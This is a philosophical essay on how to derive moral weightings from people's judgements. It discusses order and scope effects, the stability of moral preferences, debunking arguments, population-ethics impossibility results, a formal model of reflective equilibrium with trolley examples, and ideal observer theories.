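Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that if sensitivity to order made these judgements unreliable, deliberation, testimony, memory and perception would be unreliable too, because they are sensitive to order in the same sense. They have a point, since someone who learns something from the first case *should* answer the second differently. However, a researcher fitting weights will still get different numbers from people who saw Push first and people who saw Switch first.

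### Ignoring the number affected

Some felt judgements barely change with the number of individuals at stake, a pattern that psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The number of birds was 2,000 for the first group, 20,000 for the second and 200,000 for the third, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Dividing by the number of birds gives a weight of 4 cents per bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the third.

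The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling it gives them. A less damning explanation is that the survey also described the birds as a share of the total population, and that share was small in every version. Another is that people may set aside a fixed sum for a cause, in which case the dollar figure is weak evidence of how much they think each bird matters.

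People pay much more attention to numbers when they can compare them. The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked for donations towards treatment for sick children. People who saw only one appeal gave more if it was for one identified child than if it was for a group of eight, but those who had to choose between the two appeals tended to choose the group. Side-by-side comparison may also explain why Moral Machine respondents so strongly favoured sparing more lives.

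A weighting fitted to judgements of each outcome on its own could give an extra life almost no value, while one fitted to direct comparisons could give it a great deal. Most people shown both results would probably reject the first, which is a good reason to ask them for comparisons. But researchers shouldn't automatically correct every answer that ignores numbers. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers should not count in choosing whom to save, and said he would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five. His answers would look like scope insensitivity, but they would reflect a carefully considered view.

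### Asking the same question again

The order and scope experiments mostly compare different groups of people. Testing how steady one person's judgements are requires asking her the same question more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people to choose between kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies had 52 participants. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the repetition harder to notice.

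In three of these comparisons, nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, and participants repeated their usual answer more than 99% of the time on average. In the other three, which divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one of the comparisons). Participants could also go back after each choice, but did so in under 2% of the repeated trials. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either, since in one of the comparisons that people answered almost perfectly consistently, the patients differed on all five.

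Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's choices and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together. The logistic formula predicts this even for a person whose weights never change. She may also be indifferent between the patients, in which case she can consistently give different answers on different days.

Boerstler and colleagues then looked for changes in the weighting as a whole. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people.

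Part of the shortfall comes from the fitting. A simulated participant who applied a fixed rule without error scored only 88.6% on the same test, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but wavering on close calls would also lower the agreement between two sessions, and the simulation did not include it.

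A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence that people's weights themselves change. It analysed 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the patients differed on many competing features. The researchers also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. If a person's weights stay fixed and only her answers are noisy, the model should be equally inaccurate no matter how much later it is tested. But for the 153 participants who were least stable overall, its errors grew as more questions went by, in three of the four sessions used for training. This suggests that their weights drifted within days.

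### Error or a change of mind

Drift in a person's judgements can be an improvement. Someone who has thought about kidney patients for a week may know better what she cares about than she did on the first day. We would then want to use her later answers, unless they changed only because she was bored, in which case we would want the earlier ones.

Suppose Ana faces the same choice ten times and picks the patient with dependents seven times. If her three exceptions are scattered through the series, they probably reflect noise or indifference. If they are the last three, she may have changed her mind, but the order of her answers doesn't show why. Keswani and colleagues had this problem with about half of their participants, 196 people, who gradually came to rely on fewer features. They may have got tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, or making the choices may have helped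 them work out what they really thought, and either would produce the same sequence of choices.

Repetition also can't reveal an error that stays the same, whether it is a bias, an error of fact or a prejudice. If bathroom scales always read two kilograms too high, averaging a month of readings won't help. Similarly, if every session began with Push, a respondent might give the same verdict on Switch all ten times without any sign that the order was affecting her.

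A researcher can learn more by deliberately varying the conditions or asking what prompted the change. If Ana says that she has since learned how long people survive on dialysis, and her answers changed only where waiting time was relevant, she seems to have changed her mind for a reason. The researcher can also show her both answers and ask which one she stands by, though pride might lead her to defend whichever she gave last. When a reader suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel replied that he didn't know whether this would reduce the effect or make matters worse by strengthening their wish to look consistent. He added that their answers could become stable but still be wrong.

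All of these checks also rely on a standard for what counts as a good reason to change a judgement. Learning about dialysis counts and being tired doesn't, but a moving story about one patient is harder to classify, because it could have distorted Ana's judgement or shown her something she had been ignoring.

### Discounting a judgement by its cause

Debunking arguments are meant to supply such a standard. Someone making one identifies what causes a judgement and concludes that we should give it less weight, or none. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made a well-known debunking argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He observes that for most of human evolution, people could only harm each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Natural selection plausibly left us with a strong emotional aversion to such violence, but not to killing by flipping a switch, which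 nobody could do until recently. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing has been possible for a million years or two hundred, so the extra horror we feel at Push is no reason to judge it worse than Switch.

Singer drew on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who had found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like Push. Greene argues that such felt judgements respond to physical force and closeness, which he considers morally irrelevant.

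The trolley ratings allow a rough estimate of how much difference physical contact makes. Besides Push and Switch, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a third case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to open a trapdoor and drop one person in front of the boxcar. As in Push, the victim's death is the means of saving the five, but nobody touches him. The average ratings were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch, so about half of the gap between Push and Switch remains without physical contact. In an additive weighting, the debunker would set the weight on physical contact to zero. Push would then score the same as Drop, which is still worse than Switch.

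The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. The argument needs the premises that physical contact causes the judgement and that physical contact is morally irrelevant. The first is a scientific finding, but the second is a moral judgement, and anyone who thinks that killing a man with your own hands is worse will reject it. Greene later accepted that he needs a moral premise, but replied that it can be one that hardly anyone disputes. For example, if a study showed that juries were harsher on defendants of one race, we would discount their verdicts because we already agree that race is irrelevant.

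I think this reply succeeds for race, but much less clearly for physical contact. The survey gives Greene some support. It also asked directly whether helping several people by harming one is better or worse if done in a personal, face-to-face way, and about 60% of philosophers said it was the same. Many people seem to reject in principle a distinction that they make in practice. If Ana is one of them, a debunker can take the moral premise from her own views instead of supplying it himself. But then she has two conflicting judgements, as she did about pain. She could stop treating Push as especially bad, or she could decide that face-to-face harm matters more than she had realised.

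Without a moral premise, the argument also discounts far too much. Natural selection presumably also explains why we think pain is bad, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to disqualify a judgement, all of Ana's weights on pain would have to be zero. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that impartial concern for everyone's welfare escapes this objection, because selection would have favoured caring about ourselves and our relatives instead. This may be true, but an unusual origin is no evidence that a judgement is correct.

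Likewise, research on group loyalty might show exactly why Ana gives foreigners half weight, but someone still has to judge that nationality is irrelevant before giving them full weight.

### Judgements that no weighting can satisfy

Some conflicts would remain even if Ana's judgements were stable and unbiased. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems, each showing that a set of plausible judgements about populations of different sizes is inconsistent. One of the simpler theorems uses four conditions. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes, and a life with positive welfare is worth living.

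- If everyone in a population becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living come into existence, the outcome is not worse.
- Given a group of very well-off people and a large enough group of badly-off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equally well off at a level slightly above that of the badly-off group.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
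- Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of people with lives barely worth living.

The conditions conflict, though each sounds modest on its own. Suppose that a population of 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 satisfies the fourth condition, and that lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

The first step raises the 1,000 people to 101 and adds a million people at 1. By the first condition, this is no worse than the starting population. The second step puts all 1,001,000 people at 2, so each of the original people loses 99 and each of the others gains 1. By the second condition, this is at least as good as the previous outcome if the added group is large enough, and if a million is too few, more people can be added. The last step raises everyone from 2 to 3, which is better by the third condition. A huge population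 of people with lives barely worth living is therefore better than the original 1,000 people with excellent lives. This contradicts the fourth condition, and the same steps work for any other starting population.

Every familiar formula violates at least one of the four. Adding up everyone's welfare gives 100,000 for the original population and just over 3 million for the last one, so it violates the fourth. Taking the average violates the first, because the average falls from 100 to about 1.1 when the million people arrive, even though the original people are all better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Subtracting a fixed amount, such as 5, for each person before adding up avoids preferring the huge population but, like averaging, counts the million extra lives as a loss.

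More complicated weights won't help, because the proof needs only transitivity, one of the four conditions for having a utility function. It doesn't assume that welfare can be added up. Any method that gives each population a single score is automatically transitive. Adding considerations such as fairness or natural beauty to the score also makes no difference if the populations are alike in those respects.

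Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive, and others hold that some populations can't be compared. Either view might let Ana keep all four judgements, but neither is open to her if she wants a single score for every outcome. She would then have to reject one of the four, and philosophers disagree about which. The fourth rules out what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Many used to think that implying this conclusion was enough to refute a theory, but 29 philosophers and economists argued that it is not in a joint statement published in 2021.

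## Reflective equilibrium as a way of revising judgements

Least squares reconciled Ana's three judgements about pain without her input, and gave weights that matched none of her answers. In reflective equilibrium, Ana looks for principles that would explain her judgements, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, she herself decides which to revise.

### From Goodman to Daniels

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in 1955, in a discussion of logic. He argued that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other. We accept a rule because it fits the inferences we accept, and we reject an inference because it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

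Rawls applied the method to ethics and gave it its name. Suppose Ana starts with the principle that we should always do whatever relieves the most pain. It implies that a surgeon may kill one patient and use his organs to end the suffering of five others. Ana is sure this is wrong, so she restricts the principle. The restricted principle still implies that a nurse should treat a rude patient before a polite one who is in slightly less pain. Ana had favoured the polite patient, but she can't see why manners should matter, so this time she changes her judgement instead of the principle.

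Philosophers now call Rawls's modest version, which mostly tidies up what a person already thinks, *narrow* reflective equilibrium, and his ambitious version *wide*. Norman Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 article. On his account, Ana has to make her judgements and principles fit with each other and with background theories about matters such as what a person is, what morality is for and how societies work. She can therefore reject a principle that fits her judgements well in favour of one that fits these theories better.

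Background theories support a principle only if Ana has separate reasons to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. He then claims further support for it from the theories that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is really responsible for their choices. But his only reason for believing the theory about responsibility is his original conviction, so the theories add no further support. Daniels therefore required that background theories rest at least partly on judgements other than those that support the principle. He drew a parallel with science, where a pattern that fits every observation may still be a coincidence, and its fit with the rest of science helps to show whether it is.

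### How much of the starting point survives

The judgements that enter the process can be general, such as "slavery is unjust", or particular, such as "that man shouldn't have kicked the dog". Philosophers disagree about how much to filter out in advance. David Lewis would have admitted any opinion, while Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which must meet several requirements, including that the person holds them with confidence.

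Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, keeps most of Rawls's filter but drops the confidence requirement. He imagines two principles that give different verdicts on ten cases. Someone weakly favours the first principle's verdicts in nine cases but is certain that the second is right about the tenth. If only confident judgements count, the second principle wins on the strength of that one case. Knight allows that one firm conviction might outweigh nine weak ones, but thinks the person should decide this while reflecting. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, give a similar answer to critics who want a stronger filter. They think the method works better if people examine doubtful judgements along with the rest.

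Philosophers also disagree about whether initial judgements should get extra credit for being initial. Catherine Elgin thinks they should, at least a little, because a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent when someone has ignored everything that didn't fit, and initial judgements tie the result to something outside the set. Michael DePaul disagrees. He thinks reflection may convert a person to an outlook discontinuous with her earlier one, and that experiences other than arguments can legitimately play a part. Knight agrees with DePaul, and gives the example of a middle-class white man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. The film may correct for the narrowness of his earlier experience, even though it contains no philosophy.

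DePaul contrasts this with a conservative version, in which a person changes her mind only to remove incoherence and always gives up whatever she was less committed to. He remarks that perhaps even a machine could do the rest once she has listed her initial judgements.

### A model that a computer can run

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of reflective equilibrium. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments that determine which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she currently accepts. Her *theory*, T, is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles. The theory must be consistent with all the arguments. The commitments only have to avoid including both a sentence and its negation, so she can accept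 sentences that the arguments show to be in conflict.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A, S and F measure how well the combination meets three standards, and the three α's are weights that add up to 1. Each measure has a maximum of 1. In the definitions, N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- **Account** measures how well the theory explains the commitments. A = 1 − (d/N)², where d goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no commitment.
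- **Systematicity** rewards theories that get a lot out of a few principles. S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- **Faithfulness** measures how close the person has stayed to where she began. F = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of her initial commitments that she has since denied or dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

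Baumberger and Brun describe an equilibrium as a stable balance between a "conservative" pull from the initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from the goals of enquiry. In the model, faithfulness supplies the conservative pull. If faithfulness had no weight, any single principle paired with exactly the commitments it implies would get a perfect score, however little those commitments resembled the person's initial ones.

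The computer picks the theory with the highest Z given the current commitments, then the commitments with the highest Z given that theory, and repeats until neither step changes anything. When several options tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. The process always ends, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

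The process can end at a combination of theory and commitments that is not the best overall, because some improvements require changing both at once. Beisbart and colleagues started the process from 500 random sets of commitments, and it reached a best combination in 95% of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. They call such a combination a full reflective equilibrium.

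### The bystander and the trolley

For a worked example, Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- **Judge:** A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- **Bystander:** A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that one workman dies instead of five.
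- **Bridge:** A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- **No Killing:** A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

No Killing implies Judge and Bridge, and contradicts Bystander. Suppose Ana begins with Judge, Bystander and Bridge and has no view on No Killing. Her three commitments are consistent with each other. Freivogel's weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

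The first step is to choose a theory. No Killing explains two of Ana's commitments but contradicts the third, which adds 1 to d. Ana also hasn't yet accepted No Killing itself, which adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. A theory with one principle has a systematicity of 1, and faithfulness is also 1 because Ana hasn't changed her mind about anything yet. So Z is 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.942.

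The obvious alternative is to adopt Judge, Bystander and Bridge as three separate principles. Together they imply that No Killing is false, since it would rule out Bystander. Ana has no view on that yet, so d is 0.3 and account is 0.994. But three principles that imply only four sentences give a systematicity of 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. Z is then 0.909, and the computer chooses No Killing instead.

The second step revises Ana's commitments to suit the new theory. She accepts No Killing itself, which does not reduce faithfulness. Z is 0.966 if she keeps Bystander despite the contradiction, 0.991 if she drops it and has no view, and 0.994 if she denies it. Denying a judgement reduces faithfulness no more than dropping it does, and it fits the theory better, so Ana now thinks that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

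The third step is to search for a better theory. There is none, because No Killing already implies everything Ana accepts and nothing else, so the process has reached a full equilibrium. The table compares No Killing with three rival theories.

| Where Ana could end up | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts No Killing, denies Bystander | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 |
| Keeps only Bystander and what it implies | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
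| Accepts No Killing, keeps Bystander anyway | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Keeps all three as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 |

Keeping all three judgements, which is probably the position most people would recognise as their own, ranks last, even below forgetting about the judge and the bridge altogether. This ranking is hard to believe. It arises because the systematicity measure gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, even if that principle implies almost nothing. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) acknowledge shortcomings in this measure and discuss replacements in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

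The result also depends on the three weights. Keeping all three judgements scores higher than giving up Bystander if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, for example, keeping them scores 0.988 and giving up Bystander scores 0.975. With weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, Ana accepts No Killing but also keeps Bystander, which makes her initially consistent commitments inconsistent.

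Freivogel took his sentences from a reconstruction of a 2008 article in which Judith Jarvis Thomson gave up her earlier view that the bystander may divert the trolley. The model reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Thomson argued that someone who wouldn't make a sacrifice himself isn't entitled to impose it on another person, but no sentence in this small example expresses that thought. Ana gives up Bystander only because one principle explains her other two judgements.

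The model can even discard a judgement that conflicts with nothing. In one test case, Beisbart and colleagues start with five commitments and two possible principles. Each principle explains three of the commitments and contradicts one. They do equally well, so the computer picks one at random. The chosen principle neither implies nor contradicts one remaining commitment. The model first keeps this commitment as a second principle, then removes it from the theory because the simpler theory scores better. Finally, it drops the commitment too, because this gains 0.0071 in weighted account and loses only 0.0061 in weighted faithfulness. Many people have isolated convictions, such as those about promises or the treatment of the dead, and wouldn't regard isolation as a reason to abandon them.

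### Is the method too conservative?

Critics have more often complained that reflective equilibrium changes people's judgements too little. Singer made this objection in 1974, and so has Brandt. People can usually make their views coherent with a few small repairs, so someone who starts with prejudices will probably end with a more coherent version of much the same prejudices.

Whether this is true of the model depends heavily on its weights. Freivogel and Cacean tested the original model and three variants on random lists of sentences and arguments, with 36 sets of weights. Their chapter *Consistency* reports that when the initial commitments contradicted each other, given the arguments, the contradiction was gone from 50% of the original model's best-scoring combinations. When the initial commitments were consistent, they stayed consistent 95% of the time.

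The 50% figure mostly reflects which weights the simulations covered. In the variants that measure deviations without squaring them, the best combinations always remove a contradiction if account has more weight than faithfulness, and never remove it if faithfulness has more. Of the 36 weightings tested, 16 favoured account, 16 favoured faithfulness and 4 weighted them equally, so an average near one half is unsurprising. In the original model, removal also becomes more common as account gains weight relative to faithfulness, but the change is more gradual.

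Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of initial commitments from which the others follow, and accepts exactly what that set implies. The other leaves consistent commitments alone and gives up one at random when commitments are inconsistent. Across 11,250 simulations with two settings of the weights, the model did better in some comparisons and worse in others. Freivogel concludes that the method is not too conservative, provided that account and systematicity are given most of the weight. He has since published a full article on the objection, *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (2024).

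The simulations show that, with suitable weights, the method can move people far from where they started, contrary to one criticism of it. In the trolley example, it overturns a judgement that most people find obvious. But the sentences in the simulations have no content, and a prejudice can do well on everything the simulations measure, which is contradictions, simplicity and distance from the starting point.

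### Coherent prejudice

Suppose Ana again gives half weight to the pain of foreigners. She makes three particular judgements, each putting a citizen's pain ahead of a foreigner's somewhat worse pain. The principle that a foreigner's pain counts for half implies all three. The principle and judgements have the same structure as in the trolley example, except that the principle contradicts none of the judgements. Ana adopts the principle, keeps all her initial judgements and scores 1 on all three measures. Her prejudiced view therefore has a Z of 1 whatever the weights are, which is higher than the 0.994 for the person who changed her mind about the trolley.

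Suppose Ana also has a fourth conviction, that nationality makes no difference to how much a pain matters. It contradicts the principle and all three of her particular judgements, so she has to give something up. With Freivogel's weights, keeping the prejudice and abandoning the conviction scores 0.996, while doing the reverse scores 0.964, because the three biased judgements together outweigh the single impartial one.

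This happens partly because the model counts every commitment equally. Beisbart and colleagues say that one could easily give commitments different strengths, and if Ana held her belief in impartiality firmly enough, it would then prevail. But a bigot might hold his prejudice just as firmly, and Brandt objected that strength of belief is no evidence of credibility.

Defenders can fairly reply that this is narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, Ana would also have to consider arguments against her principle, the psychology of group loyalty and the views of foreigners. Knight adds that she should seek out experiences that offset the biases of her upbringing. This process would probably change many people's judgements. It could also supply the moral premise that debunking arguments need, if Ana came to think that group loyalty distorts her judgements.

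It wouldn't move everyone, however, and some defenders accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a scientist who is immovably committed to creationism. He may follow every scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and we don't blame scientific procedure for that. But the comparison helps less than it seems to, because fossils and genes are evidence against the creationist whatever he believes. To say that the contented bigot is wrong, we have to judge that his pain principle is false, and the method gives us only our own equilibrium as a basis for that judgement. A realist may be satisfied with that, since she thinks there is a fact that the bigot has missed. But someone who thinks that the right kind of reflection makes moral claims true has to explain why the bigot's reflection was the wrong kind.

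Singer has a different objection to the widened method, which is that it becomes "close to vacuous". If it can include every argument, even the arguments against relying on moral judgements, then it amounts to the advice to think about everything. Scanlon concedes much of this but points out that the method still forbids declaring a class of judgements justified before the process begins, or excluding a class from it. Deriving ethics from a few self-evident axioms, while ignoring all judgements about cases, would break these rules. But they don't determine how Ana should resolve any particular conflict.

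### Principles and weights

Weight fitting keeps a person's answers fixed and treats any mismatch with the fitted weights as noise. In reflective equilibrium, Ana can look at a mismatch and decide that her answer was wrong. This makes reflective equilibrium more suitable for finding out what she would think on reflection. It also makes success harder to check, because a statistician can take a poor fit as a warning, but Ana can always get a perfect fit by revising enough of her judgements.

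The two methods also produce different things. Reflective equilibrium produces a weighting only if one of the principles is a weighting. No Killing assigns no weights, so it gives no exchange rate between deaths and other harms, and can't rank two options that it permits. But a principle can be a weighting, since Knight explicitly allows people to build hybrid theories by giving their own weight to each part of several existing theories.

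Ana's conflicting judgements about pain show how the model scores numerical principles. Suppose the model's list contains her three judgements (1 severe = 10 moderate, 1 moderate = 10 mild, 1 severe = 20 mild) and four possible principles, which weight severe, moderate and mild pains at 100:10:1, 20:10:1, 20:2:1, and 34.2:5.85:1 (the least-squares compromise). The first three principles each contradict one judgement and score 0.998, while the compromise contradicts all three and scores 0.982.

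The compromise did best under least squares because it was fairly close to all of Ana's answers. The model doesn't measure closeness, so a ratio of 5.85 contradicts "10" just as much as a ratio of 1,000 does. It also provides no way to choose between the three winners except at random, even though two of them favour the clinic's second programme and one favours the first. One could refine the sentences (for example, "a severe pain matters at least five times as much as a moderate one"), but someone would have to decide how finely to divide the scale. A real person would presumably do better, because she could ask herself which of her answers she had thought about least, or notice that she had pictured a different kind of pain each time.

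Freivogel chose weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 for account, systematicity and faithfulness by searching for values with which the process often ends in a full equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues used 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in their own examples, and they describe several ways to choose the weights. Certain weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, in which case one could look for values that give the results its defenders expect. The right weights might instead depend on the topic. Or each person might choose her own, though Beisbart and colleagues admit that the method would then give little specific advice and could seem arbitrary.

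Looking for values that give the expected results would be a kind of weight fitting too, with philosophers' judgements about good reasoning as the data. Those judgements can also conflict. For example, someone who thinks Thomson was right to give up her view of the bystander would choose different weights from someone who thinks she should have kept it.

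## Idealising the person who judges

In reflective equilibrium, Ana revises her judgements one by one, with whatever knowledge and temperament she has. Another approach is to describe someone better placed than Ana to decide, ask what that person would want or approve of, and use the answer as a standard for Ana.

### Four ideal judges

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosophers Adam Smith and Francis Hutcheson. Its best-known modern version comes from Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis later proposed versions that stay closer to the actual person.

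| Ideal judge | What improves | What stays fixed | Whose wants count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Knowledge, perception, impartiality, calm, consistency | Ordinary human nature, but nothing particular to Ana | The observer's own reaction to the act |
| Brandt's informed person | Exposure to facts and logic | The rest of Ana's psychology | What she would then want for herself |
| Railton's ideal advisor | Knowledge of herself and her situation, and reasoning about means | Ana's underlying motivations | What she would want the actual Ana to want |
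| Lewis's imaginative valuer | Imagination | Ana's dispositions to value things | What she would then want herself to want |

In Firth's analysis of moral language, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture each one as vividly as if she were seeing it. Her knowledge can't include moral facts, because the theory would then explain wrongness by appeal to someone who already knows what is wrong. She has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for anyone involved. Firth wanted moral statements to mean the same thing whoever makes them, so there can't be one observer for Ana and another for Ben. This makes his theory awkward for extrapolating Ana's judgements, because the observer has hardly anything in common with Ana in particular.

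He also left out love and compassion. He argues, in a passage Campbell quotes, that these traits help a judge only because they are closely related to knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell's own observer is informed, rational and benevolent, with the simplest psychology that allows those traits. Benevolence here means caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures. The resulting theory is a kind of utilitarianism and implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Campbell accepts. Whether anything besides welfare matters therefore depends largely on whether the observer is defined as benevolent.

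Brandt called his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts and any errors of logic, without anyone praising her or pressuring her to reach a particular answer. The desires that survive this process are rational. Suppose Ana gives foreigners' pain half weight because of something her father used to say. Brandt would call this bias irrational if it fades when she keeps the facts in mind, but otherwise he has to call it rational, however ugly it is.

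Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who is dehydrated without realising it and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie need not be thirsty, so Railton asks what the informed person would want *for* the actual one. Similarly, an Ana who already knew everything would not need patients' accounts of their pain, but she might well want the actual Ana to read them.

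For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. Someone who enjoys a rival's failure but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. He thinks things are valuable if we would value them under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means grasping as completely as we can what they would be like. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

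Brandt and Railton used informed desires mainly to say what is good for a person, but a moral weighting must also cover other people's interests. Ana's informed wants about her own life won't show how she would weigh a stranger's pain against her neighbour's. One can ask the informed Ana about other people too, but that extends these theories. Railton himself tied moral rightness to a standpoint that counts everybody's interests equally, rather than to any one person's informed desires.

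### Too much for one mind

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel each argued that no single mind could have all the information these theories require. Sobel's example is an informed person choosing among all the first kisses she might have. To choose well, she would need to know what each would be like, but once she has had a few, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

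Pain raises the same difficulty. A first migraine can be terrifying because the sufferer may think she is having a stroke. By her fortieth, she knows it will pass. If Ana had lived through every kind of pain, she would know each kind as someone used to it, but many of the people whose pain she has to weigh are feeling it for the first time.

One possible fix is to wipe her memory after each experience and restore all the memories at the end. Every first migraine would then feel to her like a first migraine. But she would still compare the experiences at the end, when she knows how harmless her earlier terror turned out to be and is remembering it rather than feeling it. Lewis's version is less demanding, since she only has to imagine the experiences. But she has to imagine them accurately, including those of people with quite different personalities and beliefs, and it isn't obvious that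 one person could do this for a monk and a gambler at once.

The objection is strongest against theories that rank whole lives. Ana's weighting covers three grades of pain, and she could come to understand those much better than she does now. An incomplete forecast can still improve on her present one. This helps people who treat the informed Ana as an adviser more than people who think her wants *make* things valuable, because the latter need there to be a fact about what she would want. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, but he doesn't claim to have answered his own objection.

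### Advice from a stranger

Even if a fully informed Ana is possible, the actual Ana might have no reason to listen to her. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which is roughly what full information would take. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world made of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in intricate patterns. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal in terms a human could follow, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and he doesn't think the machines are conscious. Carlsmith could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

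It's hard to say whether Carlsmith should believe Galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe grew out of Carlsmith's own psychology and may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, but he may also have changed so much that his wants no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith's. People deciding whether to put down a sick dog don't usually ask what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. Anyone who thinks that question is irrelevant for dogs needs a reason to think it matters for people.

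Railton intended his theory to avoid this kind of problem. He thought that a person's good shouldn't be "intolerably alienating", so it must connect with what can move her. Sobel argues that informed desires have this connection. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on trying it, it suits her, even if she has no desire for it now. People ask locals where to eat for the same reason, and don't think the answer imposes alien desires on them.

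That is convincing for ice cream and restaurants, partly because the person can try the food and find out, and her tastes stay the same when she does. But Carlsmith can't check galaxy Joe's advice without becoming galaxy Joe, and by then he would agree with it whether or not it had been good advice for the man he was at the start.

A smaller idealisation is easier to trust. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself who can go anywhere in space and time, watch other people's lives closely and see how different choices would play out. The ghost has unlimited patience but isn't much cleverer than he is, and can't rewrite its own mind. He would be inclined to listen if this ghost told him not to do something. His confidence drops as he imagines the ghost copying itself, enhancing itself and building a civilisation, even though each step gives it more knowledge.

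### Why idealise at all?

A moral realist can easily explain why Ana should consult a better judge, because a better judge is more likely to get the moral facts right. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that people who deny independent moral facts can't use this explanation. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to change the battery in her watch, since a watch can be wrong about the time. If the time were whatever her watch displayed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, if Ana's attitudes create value, it is hard to see what is wrong with the attitudes she already has.

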